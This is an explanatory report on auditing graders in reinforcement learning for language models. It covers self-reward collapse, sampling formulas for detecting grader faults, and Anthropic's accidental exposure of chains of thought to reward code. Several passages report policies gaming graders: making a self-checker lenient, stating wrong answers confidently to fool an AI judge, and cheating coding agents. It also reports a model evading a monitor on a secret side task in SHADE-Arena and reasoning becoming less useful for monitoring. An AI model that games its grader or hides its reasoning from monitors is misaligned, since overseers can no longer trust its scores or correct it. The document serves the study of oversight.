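The extreme case of shared error is a model that supplies its own reward. In majority-vote training, the policy attempts a problem several times, and the most common answer becomes the answer key. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and eight attempts produce 14 twice and six other wrong answers once each. The vote makes 14 the key, but only two of the eight scores are wrong, because the other six attempts are correctly marked wrong. Training on these scores then makes 14 more likely. Once all eight attempts give 14, the policy gets a perfect reward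 and every score is wrong.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, saw this pattern in a small Qwen model trained on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training on majority-vote answers worked as well as training on the true answers, and sometimes better. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning the settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Other self-generated rewards failed differently. Rewarding the model for giving its whole response a high probability made answers ever shorter, and rewarding low uncertainty at each word made them repetitive.

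This appears to happen because these rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers. When He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, its answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22 it just became more confident, which helps if its first choice is usually correct.

Collapse also depends on the number of problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that training on one problem slightly changes the model's answers to all the others, and that with enough problems these side effects can reinforce one another until the model gives the same answer to everything. In a small model, removing the direction of change shared across problems prevented the collapse.

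Average accuracy can hide lost abilities. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve 0.7%, while their average accuracy held steady or rose.

A model can also grade itself by checking its responses against a list of requirements. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that when the same network writes and checks, training can raise the score by improving the responses or by making the checker more lenient. Without safeguards, the checker came to approve almost everything, and the model's score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 steps. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes a model that judges its own responses, but reports that its scoring is robust.

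Other results show that collapse is not inevitable. *Two is better than one* (2026) combined a reward for agreement between answers with a reward for confidence, and the combination resisted collapse where each reward had failed alone. The paper claims "not universal immunity", and each result comes from a single run. He and colleagues also report steady improvement from self-checking on tasks where an answer is much easier to check than to find, such as factoring a number, where the model can check its answer by multiplying the factors. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, a method that only stabilises training cannot correct a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

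### What a small number of outside answers can do

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, added a limited supply of true answers to majority-vote training. For Qwen3-8B, the average score on six maths benchmarks depended heavily on which problems received them:

| Source of the answer key | Average score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20% of problems, votes for the rest | 35.5 |
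| True answers for a chosen 20%, reliable votes kept, the rest dropped | 43.6 |
| True answers for all problems | 44.6 |

The random answers did not help because wrong votes on the other 80% of problems kept training the policy toward wrong answers. The successful method looked for problems where the true answer would change the update most. In the group of eight rollouts from the first section, three gave the correct answer, 12. If the other five all gave 14, the vote would choose 14 and reverse the sign of every advantage, giving the correct rollouts −1.29 instead of +1.29. The true answer would correct this, but it would change nothing in a group where the majority was already right.

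Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to find such problems in advance, using signals such as response length and how much the answers agreed. One estimated whether the vote was right, and the other how much a correction would matter. They also discarded doubtful problems for which they had no true answer, which probably explains part of the gain. A version that selected corrections using exact knowledge of which mattered most, but kept every remaining vote, scored only 39.5.

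With about 17,000 problems, 20% is roughly 3,400 true answers in each pass through the data. Wang and colleagues took them from an existing answer key, so the experiment does not show that people could have supplied them at a reasonable cost or without mistakes. The experiment also tested a way to correct the vote's errors rather than estimate how common they are. Choosing problems where the vote is probably wrong is useful for training, but a developer who treated those problems as a representative sample would overestimate the error rate.

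An outside check can help even when it is often wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that checked answers with software tools, and only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted were correct. Giving extra weight to the votes it supported beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding every answer it rejected made results worse. A plausible reason for the benefit is that the verifier's mistakes differed from the policy's.

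A policy can learn to exploit a second grader too, so more outside grading does not always help. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) studied image generators that score their own pictures. A small amount of grading by a three-member outside panel separated real improvement from exploitation, which a penalty for moving away from the starting model could not do. Results peaked when outside grading made up one-sixteenth of the total, and declined as that share grew. An audit can avoid this problem by keeping some of its judgements out of training.

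### The case for AI oversight

Several results suggest that AI models can supervise training well with little human help. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues at Anthropic), crowdworkers judged a model trained on AI labels about harm to be less harmful than one trained on human labels. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared training on a dataset's true answers with training on a teacher model's answers. The average over nine benchmarks was 35.6 with true answers and 35.1 with the teacher's for one policy, 31.5 and 32.0 for a second, and 43.9 and 41.8 for a third. These scores are close enough for many purposes, and where no answer key exists, using a teacher model is far cheaper than creating one.

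In both cases, though, the evidence that AI feedback worked came from other sources. Crowdworkers compared the Anthropic models, and benchmarks with known answers ranked the others. The same holds for AI models that choose training data. Yang and colleagues want models to run the whole cycle of improvement, including evaluation, without continuous human supervision. One of their examples is FineWeb-Edu, a web dataset filtered using an AI model's ratings. It improved results on two sets of exam questions with answer keys by 12% and 24%.

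A deeper challenge comes from weak-to-strong generalization, in which researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2023 in which the strong model corrected some of the weaker model's errors without seeing the right answers. This probably happens because the strong model already has a good idea of the task, and the intended rule can be easier to learn than the weaker model's scattered mistakes. If this happened reliably, a developer could tolerate a flawed grader.

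A student model does not reliably correct its teacher's mistakes, because it also learns some of them, especially those that follow a simple pattern. A developer who has only the teacher's labels cannot tell whether the student has corrected the mistakes or learned them. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 20 of 100 items, and the student differs from it on 10. The student may have corrected 10 errors or added 10 new ones, but it scores 90% against the teacher's labels either way. The researchers could report a success because they had true labels to test against.

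Harris and colleagues tried to make such corrections more dependable. In their method, every training prompt describes the grader, including its bias. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better grader than any used in training. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. The simulated graders gave it 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how easily they were swayed. After ordinary training, the model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. When the training prompts described the graders accurately and the test prompt described a strict one, it accepted an average of 21.6% across nine runs. Six of those runs improved greatly, and three failed.

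With shuffled descriptions, the model still accepted 47.6% of wrong answers. The method therefore needs a reasonably accurate account of each grader's bias, which an audit would supply. In this experiment, the true answers came from arithmetic. In a second experiment, on political even-handedness, an AI judge scored the responses, and it was related to the model that had written the training examples. The share of even-handed responses rose from 49.8% to 64.8%, but Harris and colleagues treat this only as evidence of the direction of change, partly because the judge may favour writing like its own. The original model, before any training on slanted examples, scored 82.0%, although it refused more often.

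The most practical argument for AI oversight is volume. An AI monitor could read all 150,000 responses in the training run described in the first section, a job that would take one person more than six years. Monitors can also be effective. Gupta and Joshi report that an AI auditing agent flagged all six runs in which policies had exploited a bias that researchers planted in the judge. Another AI detector did less well on artificial examples of cheating by coding agents. Comparing ten attempts at a time raised its score from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect, but it scored between 0 and 0.4 on cheating that depended on the meaning of the code.

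Researchers could calculate these scores because they had created the cheating or bias themselves and knew where it was. On real training data, a person can quickly confirm or dismiss an alarm, but a fault the monitor misses raises no alarm to check. In the goblin case, OpenAI's coding agent compared the rewards of outputs with and without certain words, but only after people had noticed the words. A monitor helps find faults, but a developer still needs to check the items it passed to know how many it missed.

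### Outside checks that do not need a person

By this argument, the graders need a check from outside, but it does not have to be human. A formal proof is the clearest alternative. In *JURY-RL*, the model being trained attempts a problem eight times, and other models translate the problem and the most common answer into Lean's formal language and search for a proof. If they find one, the attempts that gave that answer earn a reward. If not, the method slightly penalises that answer and favours the more popular of the remaining ones.

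This gave the three policies average scores of 35.4, 31.9 and 43.9, almost the same as training on the true answers. These scores depended on the proofs. When the researchers rewarded the most common answer even after the search for a proof had failed, the first policy scored 28.3, below the 32.6 it reached with simple majority voting.

Only 84.5% of the answers that the proof system accepted on the training problems were correct, compared with 75.9% for an AI judge. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to steps before the proof, such as the translation into Lean, which might turn "at least three" into "exactly three", and not to Lean itself. The system also failed to certify 12% of correct answers. Finding these errors required a reference outside the proof system, and proofs can't help with tasks that nobody can state formally, such as writing a condolence letter.

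Real-world outcomes can also serve as a check. A weather forecast can be compared with the next day's measured temperature, which no AI model's opinion can change. But many outcomes arrive too late to guide training, such as the results of advice about saving for retirement. Others have several causes, so a patient who received bad advice may still recover because of good care. Others leave no obvious trace. The faulty patch that sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website could have run for months without an error message, and someone would have had to read the code or test that behaviour to find the fault.

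## How many checks are needed to detect a fault

When neither a proof nor a later outcome can show whether a grader was right, someone has to read a sample of what it graded. Finding out whether a fault exists takes far fewer checks than measuring how common it is, because one clear example is enough to show that it exists. A developer who finds a single rollout in which the grader accepted an empty answer can start looking for the cause without knowing how many others there are.

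### The chance of seeing at least one affected item

Suppose a fault affects a share p of all rollouts, and a checker picks n of them at random and always recognises the fault. The first rollout is free of it with probability 1 − p, the first two are both free of it with probability (1 − p)², and all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case the checker sees the fault at least once, so:

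chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 8% of rollouts, ten checks have a 57% chance of finding it and 36 checks have a 95% chance. For a fault that affects a fraction p of rollouts, the chance that n checks all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the sample size for a 95% chance of detection, which is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Share of items affected | Chance that 100 checks find it | Checks for a 95% chance | Time at two minutes per check |
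|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 | about 1 hour |
| 1% | 63% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

Detecting a fault that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many checks. At two minutes per check, one person can rule out a common fault in a morning, but would need about half a year of full-time work to rule out a fault that affects one item in 10,000. Two minutes is enough to see whether a grader's input contains something it shouldn't, but not to judge a long answer. If each check took an hour, the 299 checks in the second row would take nearly two months.

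The 95% target is a convention. A developer who wants a 99% chance of detection needs about one and a half times as many checks, for example 459 instead of 299.

### What a clean sample shows

Often the checker finds nothing. The same formula then gives the highest rate at which a clean sample would still have been reasonably likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 again, and using the fact that ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives:

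upper limit on the fault's rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean checks the limit is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. The approximation is good even for fairly small samples. After 100 clean checks the exact limit is 2.95%, and the rule gives 3%.

The limit means that if the rate were 1% or more, at least 95% of such samples would have contained an affected item. It does not mean that the rate is below 1% with 95% probability, because that probability also depends on what else the developer knows. A developer who has already found two similar faults in the same code has good reason to suspect a third, even after 300 clean checks.

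### Why the size of the pipeline hardly matters

The formula does not include the number of rollouts in the training run. That number matters when the sample is a large part of the run, because each unaffected rollout checked and set aside makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to be affected. In a batch of 100 rollouts with 8 affected, 31 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one affected rollout. With the same 8% affected, it takes 36 checks in a run of 150,000 rollouts or 15 million.

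The effect becomes noticeable again when the sample is very large. Finding a fault that affects 15 of 150,000 rollouts (0.01%) takes about 27,000 checks instead of 29,956, but 27,000 is still nearly a fifth of the run.

So a large developer cannot excuse a lack of auditing by pointing to the volume of its training data. This holds only if the fault affects the same share of rollouts as the run grows. If a fault affects a fixed number of rollouts, say one batch of 1,500 that ran on a badly configured machine, those rollouts make up 1% of a run of 150,000 but only 0.01% of a run of 15 million.

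### Factory inspection and financial audits

These calculations are much older than AI. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig at Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out how many parts an inspector should test before accepting or returning a delivery, a practice now known as acceptance sampling. Financial auditors adapted the idea to invoices and payments. To look for errors that should never occur, such as payments to nonexistent suppliers, they use discovery sampling, which is based on the detection formula above.

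Unlike a delivery of telephone parts, a policy keeps changing during the inspection, so a clean sample from the first week of a training run is no evidence about the last week. An auditor has to sample from the whole run or repeat the sampling as the run goes on.

### Anthropic's exposed chains of thought

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures about a fault of this kind. Its Claude models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive, and they try to keep graders from seeing it. If a grader penalizes a sentence such as "I'll just type in the expected value", the model may learn to leave out the sentence and keep cheating.

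Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes were all in three task areas: operating software through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths environments. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the report gives no percentage for either.

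Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which mainly concerns a similar incident at OpenAI, later blurred this by applying the 8% to all three Claude models. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report then gave separate estimates, and the one for Opus 4.6 is far lower. The blogger thezvi (2026) quotes them in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The last two columns below are calculated with the detection formula.

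| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance that 100 checks find it | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% | 1,497 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | 213 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | 1,109 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |

The figure for Mythos Preview fell from about 8% to 5.1%, possibly because the August estimates count only exposed episodes that went into training. Those estimates may also be too low. All of them are lower bounds according to thezvi, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) says Anthropic described the 2.7% that way. Anthropic also admits that it had believed almost all the leaks were closed before it found more.

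Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier error in the training of Opus 4.6, which exposed the model's reasoning to its graders in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of the run. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been visible to its graders, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this.

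### Would 100 checks have caught it?

Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, argues that the larger fault was easy to find. Someone who read 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward code would probably have caught it, if they knew the input should not include the reasoning. Redwood accepts that the earlier fault would have been harder to spot.

Checking 100 episodes will almost certainly reveal a common fault but will probably miss a very rare one. If a fault affects 8% of episodes, 100 checks will find at least one affected episode 99.98% of the time, and at 5.1% they will still do so 99.5% of the time. If it affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance falls to about 1%. The rare fault's actual rate was below 0.01%, so the chance of finding it was even smaller.

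But Redwood also makes the stronger claim that a few hours of work would have revealed the larger fault while Anthropic was training Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in time to protect Mythos Preview. If the fault affected only 0.2% of Opus 4.6's episodes, an auditor who checked 100 of them would most likely have found nothing, and could have concluded from the rule of three only that the rate was probably below 3%. A 95% chance of finding at least one affected episode would have required about 1,500 checks, or 50 hours at two minutes each. That is much more work than Redwood suggests, though still very little for a company that trains frontier models.

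Redwood describes the 8% as a share of environments, while Anthropic describes it as a share of episodes. The difference can matter because each environment, or task setting, supplies many episodes. Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments, and the 20 with the fault are used in training a little over four times as often as the others. The fault then affects 8% of episodes but only 2% of environments. Checking 100 random episodes would almost certainly reveal it, while checking 100 random environments would reveal it about 88% of the time. The advantage of checking by environment is that, if the fault is in an environment's code and occurs every time, one episode is enough to show whether that environment has it.

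Reading the exact input matters as much as the number of checks, because an auditor who saw only answers and scores could review every affected episode without noticing the exposure.

A sample also cannot detect faults in items it could not have included. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) summarises another failure that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on a system that collected feedback from contractors. A setting intended for internal tests had switched off both the blocking and the logs. About 50,000 people held 133 million conversations on that system. The fault affected every conversation there, so one check of whether the classifier was running would have found it. But Anthropic had left the system out of its risk assessment, and a random sample of any size from the systems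 it did assess would have missed the fault.

### Whether the exposure changed any rewards

Reward code that receives the reasoning does not necessarily use it. In office work or graphical interface tasks, a grader may check only whether the right file exists or whether a cell contains the right number, so its score doesn't depend on what the policy wrote beforehand. If all the affected graders worked like that, the error was careless but harmless.

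Anthropic's account makes this unlikely. The reward code included preference models in some cases, and the company accepts that this would have put some training pressure on the reasoning. Suppose two rollouts produce the same spreadsheet, but the reasoning in one of them mentions a shortcut that the user had ruled out. A preference model whose input includes the reasoning may well score that rollout lower, and training will then make such admissions rarer. The same could happen with an AI judge instructed to consider only whether the task was completed.

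In April, Anthropic said it did not know whether this had a significant effect on Mythos Preview. It also reported that, in transcripts with long chains of thought, the model's rate of undetected success on SHADE-Arena had risen from about 0% to about 3.8%. In that test, a model tries to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed that the exposure had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, although it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful in general.

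Neither result identifies the cause, because Mythos Preview was also much more capable than the models before it. A contributor to Redwood Research's post thinks the accidents were not the main reason Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. In this contributor's view, the models sometimes reason in the visible answer, which graders are supposed to read, and what they learn there carries over to the chain of thought. Anthropic mentions that earlier models may have had an influence. Mythos Preview began its training on transcripts from older models, which had learned from still older ones, and some of those had been under pressure to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

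This dispute is a reason for the auditor to look for the exposure rather than its effects. Suppose the grader reacted to the reasoning in only one in ten exposed episodes. The exposure occurs in 8% of episodes and takes 36 checks to find, but the changed scores would occur in only 0.8% and take 373 checks. They would also be harder to recognise, because the auditor would have to work out what each score would have been without the reasoning.

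### When the checker can miss the fault

The formula so far assumes that anyone who reads an affected item will notice the fault. If a checker recognises it with probability s, each random item reveals the fault with probability p × s, so the formula becomes:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ

A checker who notices a fault in half the cases where it occurs must review about twice as many items, or 598 instead of 299 for a fault that affects 1% of rollouts. In Redwood's example, a checker who hasn't been told about the rule against exposing reasoning might question a violation only one time in twenty. At that rate (s = 5%), the chance that 100 checks of Mythos Preview's episodes would reveal the fault falls from 99.98% to 33%.

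Even that may be too optimistic, because it assumes that every item is a new chance to notice the fault. A person who doesn't know that the reasoning should be absent will probably make the same mistake on all hundred items. Suppose half of a company's checkers know the rule and always apply it, and the other half never do. The average s is then 50%, and the formula gives a 98% chance of detection in 100 checks. But if one person does all 100, the chance is only about 50%, and giving that person another thousand items will not raise it. Briefing the checkers clearly or splitting the items between several people would.

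The value of s also depends on the fault. Anthropic tested a key part of its automated training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking. The monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to rate the problem as severe. One example it did not catch reliably was a policy that stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it. Anyone who relied on the 90% figure would overestimate their chance of finding this fault, which is a kind of error that grader audits are meant to catch.

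Developers often have no estimate of s. Before training, Anthropic checks its environments for rewards that a policy could exploit or that conflict with the instructions. These checks found numerous problems in the environments for Mythos Preview, but the company had not measured how many they missed, and it knows that some got through. Without such a measurement, a clean result only puts an upper limit on p × s. After 300 clean checks that limit is 1%, so the limit on p is 2% if s is one half and 10% if s is one tenth.

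### Rollouts that come in groups

The formula also assumes that the checker draws each item separately. Reading all eight rollouts for a problem together breaks this assumption, though it is convenient because the checker has to understand the problem only once. This matters because errors tend to occur together. A wrong answer key, for instance, can affect the verdict on every rollout in the group.

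Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which verifier failures had an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across eight rollouts. This measure is 0 if errors within a group are unrelated, and 1 if a group's verdicts are always all wrong or all right. Some of the correlation may have come from the difficulty of the problems, which all the rollouts in a group share, but the verdicts overlap whatever the cause. For estimating an error rate, a sample of whole groups is worth about as much as this number of separate rollouts:

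effective sample = number of rollouts ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)

A checker who reads 100 complete groups of eight rollouts gets about as much information as from reading 170 rollouts from separate problems, since 800 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 170. The same correction reduced nine AI judges to about two effective votes.

When the aim is only to detect a fault, the loss is different and cannbe calculated from the correlation alone. If a fault affects 1% of rollouts, checking 800 rollouts from 800 different problems gives a 99.97% chance of seeing it. Checking 100 complete groups of eight gives a 63% chance if the fault always affects either every rollout in a group or none, because the other seven rollouts add nothing after the first.

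The remedy is to read one rollout per problem, and random selection across a whole run nearly achieves this. If a run of 150,000 rollouts uses groups of eight, a random sample of 299 will contain only about two pairs from the same group. Anthropic's fault was confined to three task areas, but that doesn't matter as long as every episode in the run had the same chance of selection. It would have mattered a great deal if the auditor had taken 100 episodes from programming tasks because they were easiest to obtain.

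### When some errors are normal

A single exposed chain of thought is enough to show that something is broken. Every practical grader makes some mistakes, though, so an auditor who finds a wrong verdict usually still needs to know whether the error rate is above the level the developer has decided to tolerate.

Suppose a developer accepts that up to 2% of the answers a grader passes may be wrong, and a checker reads 300 of them, chosen at random. At exactly 2%, the average sample contains six wrong answers, but chance alone will often produce seven or eight. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each number k:

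probability of k wrong answers = (number of ways to choose k items from 300) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

A grader at the tolerated rate produces ten or more wrong answers in 8.2% of samples, and eleven or more in 4.1%. A developer who wants to raise a false alarm less than 5% of the time should therefore act only when the checker finds eleven or more.

| True share of wrong answers among those accepted | Chance of finding 11 or more in 300 |
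|---|---|
| 1% | less than 0.1% |
| 2% | 4% |
| 3% | 29% |
| 5% | 89% |

The test is good at detecting a grader that is much worse than the limit but often misses one that is only slightly worse. If the true error rate were 3%, 71% of audits would raise no alarm. Finding ten or fewer wrong answers therefore does not prove that the grader meets the standard.

To show that a grader's error rate is below 2%, a developer has to reverse the test and require a result that a grader at 2% would rarely produce. Such a grader gives two or fewer wrong answers in 6.0% of samples of 300, and one or none in 1.7%, so the checker can pass the grader only after finding at most one. A grader with a true rate of 1%, half the permitted level, would still fail this test about four times in five. A result of two to ten wrong answers does not show whether the rate is above or below 2%, and the only way to narrow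 that range is to check more items. Factory inspectors face the same conflict between the supplier, who does not want good lots returned, and the customer, who does not want to accept bad ones.

Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor runs it once a week for 20 weeks on a grader at exactly 2%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 57%. Checking a second sample before stopping a run would prevent most of these. Reading whole groups would make false alarms even more common, because a few bad answer keys could supply all eleven wrong answers.

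The checker should also record what the wrong answers have in common, as well as how many there are. Six unrelated wrong answers are within the rate the developer agreed to tolerate. But if all six open with the same stock phrase, the grader may have a false positive that the policy can learn to exploit, and training could push the rate far above 2% within days. The tolerated rate for that kind of fault is close to zero, so the detection formula applies again.

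Benzinga reports that Anthropic's new controls aim to cut the exposure of reasoning to below 0.1% of episodes. By the rule of three, about 3,000 clean checks would support that claim. But if the true rate were 0.05%, half the target, a sample of 3,000 would be clean only 22% of the time. To pass reliably, the company would need either a far lower rate or a much larger sample in which it allows a few cases. With a sample that large, it makes more sense to have a program search the graders' inputs.

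## How many checks are needed to measure a grader's error rate

An auditor who only wants to detect a fault can stop at the first clear example. Measuring how common the fault is can take about thirty times as many checks, because the error rate in a small sample can differ widely from the true rate by chance. Developers need this measurement to choose between two graders or to work out how much of a rise in training score is real improvement. Grades from an AI judge can reduce the human work, but rarely by more than half.

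### Direct random checking

The simplest method is to draw graded items at random, have a person judge each one, and count the verdicts that were wrong. If the share of wrong verdicts is p and the sample has n items, then:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, so the measured rate will be within this margin of the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such audits.

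Suppose a developer expects a grader to be wrong about 10% of the time and wants to know the rate to within 2 percentage points. Solving the formula for n gives 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.02², or 865 checks. At five minutes each, they would take one person about 72 hours. Halving the margin would take four times as many checks. An auditor who only wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least one error would need 29.

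The margin must be smaller when errors are rare, because an estimate of "1%, give or take 2 points" is of little use to the developer. Measuring a 1% rate to within 0.2 points takes 9,508 checks, and a 0.1% rate to within 0.02 points takes about 96,000.

The developer has to guess p, the grader's error rate, before the audit begins. The cautious guess is 50%, which gives the largest sample, 2,401 checks for a margin of 2 points. The formula is also unreliable when a sample contains very few errors. If 100 checks find none, it gives a margin of zero, although by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 3%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a stricter formula that holds for any error rate and sample size. It requires 4,612 checks for the same 2-point margin, more than five times the 865 that the first formula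 requires when p is 10%.

False positives do the most damage in training, but their rate is harder to measure than the overall error rate because only checks of wrong answers count towards it. If 40% of a policy's answers are wrong, 1,000 random checks include about 400 wrong answers, and a false positive rate of 10% has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Once the policy has improved and only 5% of its answers are wrong, the same number of checks includes about 50 wrong answers, and the margin grows to 8.3 points.

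### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Suppose an AI judge has graded a whole run and passed 80% of the responses. That figure includes wrong answers the judge accepted and leaves out correct ones it rejected. A developer who knows how often each mistake happens can correct for both. Let q be the pass rate, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and a its false positive rate. The passes consist of s times the correct answers plus a times the wrong ones, and solving for the share of correct answers gives:

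true rate = (q − a) ÷ (s − a)

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of all responses (q = 0.80), 95% of correct responses (s = 0.95) and 30% of wrong ones (a = 0.30). The true share of correct responses is then (q − a) ÷ (s − a) = 0.50 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.77. Out of 1,000 responses, about 769 are correct and 231 are wrong. The judge accepts about 731 of the correct ones and 69 of the wrong ones, or 800 in total.

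Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the values of s and a come from a calibration set, which is a group of answers that both people and the judge have marked.

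The denominator, s − a, is the quantity J that also determines the strength of the training signal. When it is small, the correction magnifies measurement errors. If an audit of the judge above measured a as 0.35 instead of 0.30, the corrected rate would be 75%, only 2 points too low. A judge with the same s but a false positive rate of 0.75 would pass 90.4% of the same responses. If an audit measured its a as 0.80, also 5 points too high, the corrected rate would be 69%, almost 8 points too low.

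More AI grades do not solve this problem. Choi and colleagues trace the uncertainty to three measurements, q, s and a. Extra AI grades make q more precise, but s and a depend on human labels. The correction divides the errors in all three by s − a, so the variance of the result (the square of its typical error) grows as 1 ÷ (s − a)². *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites work in epidemiology showing that a corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw pass rate.

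### Reusing an old calibration

Human labels are expensive, so a developer may want to measure s and a once and apply them to every later policy. This is safe only if the judge's verdict depends on whether an answer is correct and not on which model wrote it.

Fiedler tested that assumption on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with two judges marking the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.64 for one model's maths answers and 0.67 for the other's, but 0.18 and 0.53 for their biology answers. The other judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's biology answers, with a 95% interval that included zero, so its verdicts on those answers may have been unrelated to correctness. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the worse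 one.

A simulation showed the same effect with two models whose accuracy differed by 5 points. When the judge's J was 0.3 on the weaker model and 0.6 on the stronger one, the corrected comparison was more biased than a comparison of the raw pass rates.

In training, the two models may be an early and a late version of the same policy. Suppose a developer finds that the judge passes 95% of right answers (s = 0.95) and 30% of wrong ones (a = 0.30) when the policy is right 77% of the time. The policy then learns to write more convincing wrong answers, so a rises to 0.50 while true accuracy falls to 70%. The judge now passes 81.5% of responses, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimated accuracy of 79%. The developer would conclude that accuracy had risen by 2 points, although it had fallen by 7.

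Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a calibration, and sharing it only if the difference in J could plausibly be zero. Sharing may still be unsafe, because a small sample can miss a real difference. The test also uses some of the human labels that sharing was meant to save. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) addresses a related problem, a judge whose reliability varies across kinds of output. Its estimation method incorporates the judge's true and false positive rates, and one version allows for this variation.

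### Combining many AI grades with a few human ones

The correction formula uses human labels only to learn about the judge. But if the calibration set is a random sample, the share of its answers that people marked correct is already an estimate of the true rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that information too. It works as follows for the invented table of 100 answers in the first section, treated as a random sample from a run of 150,000:

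1. The grader scores the whole run and accepts 58% of the answers.
2. People judge the 100 sampled answers and find that 60 are correct.
3. The grader accepted 55 of those 100, so on average it gives a result 5 points too low.
4. Adding 5 points to 58% gives an estimate of 63%.

The grader accepted a smaller share of answers in the sample than in the whole run, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too few correct answers. The method therefore raises the human estimate from 60% to 63%, adding the full 3-point difference however accurate the grader is. A refinement called PPI++ first multiplies the difference by a weight, which is the covariance of the human and AI grades divided by the variance of the AI grades. For this table the weight is 0.73, so the estimate becomes 62.2%. If the grader's verdicts have no relation to the truth, the weight is zero and the human estimate doesn't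 change.

A more general method, doubly robust estimation, comes from research on missing data. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats uncollected human ratings as missing values. The method predicts every human rating from the AI rating, then uses the items that people checked to correct the predictions, weighting each item by 1 divided by its chance of selection.

Suppose an AI judge passes 1,600 of 2,000 responses, and people check 200 of the 2,000 at random, so each checked response represents ten. If people reject 14 responses that the judge passed and accept 8 that it rejected, the judge passed a net 6 too many in the sample, which scales to about 60 in all 2,000. Subtracting 60 from 1,600 gives an estimate of 1,540 good responses, or 77%.

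The method is "doubly robust" because its estimate is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are correct. In most research with missing data, both are uncertain, but in an audit the developer sets the selection probabilities and therefore knows them. A bad AI judge then makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. This protection is lost if someone picks the items by hand, because nobody knows how likely each item was to be picked.

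The next table compares the three ways of using 500 human checks. It assumes a policy that is right 77% of the time, a judge that accepts 95% of correct answers, and enough AI grades to make the pass rate almost exact. The margins come from the variance formulas in Choi and colleagues and in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024).
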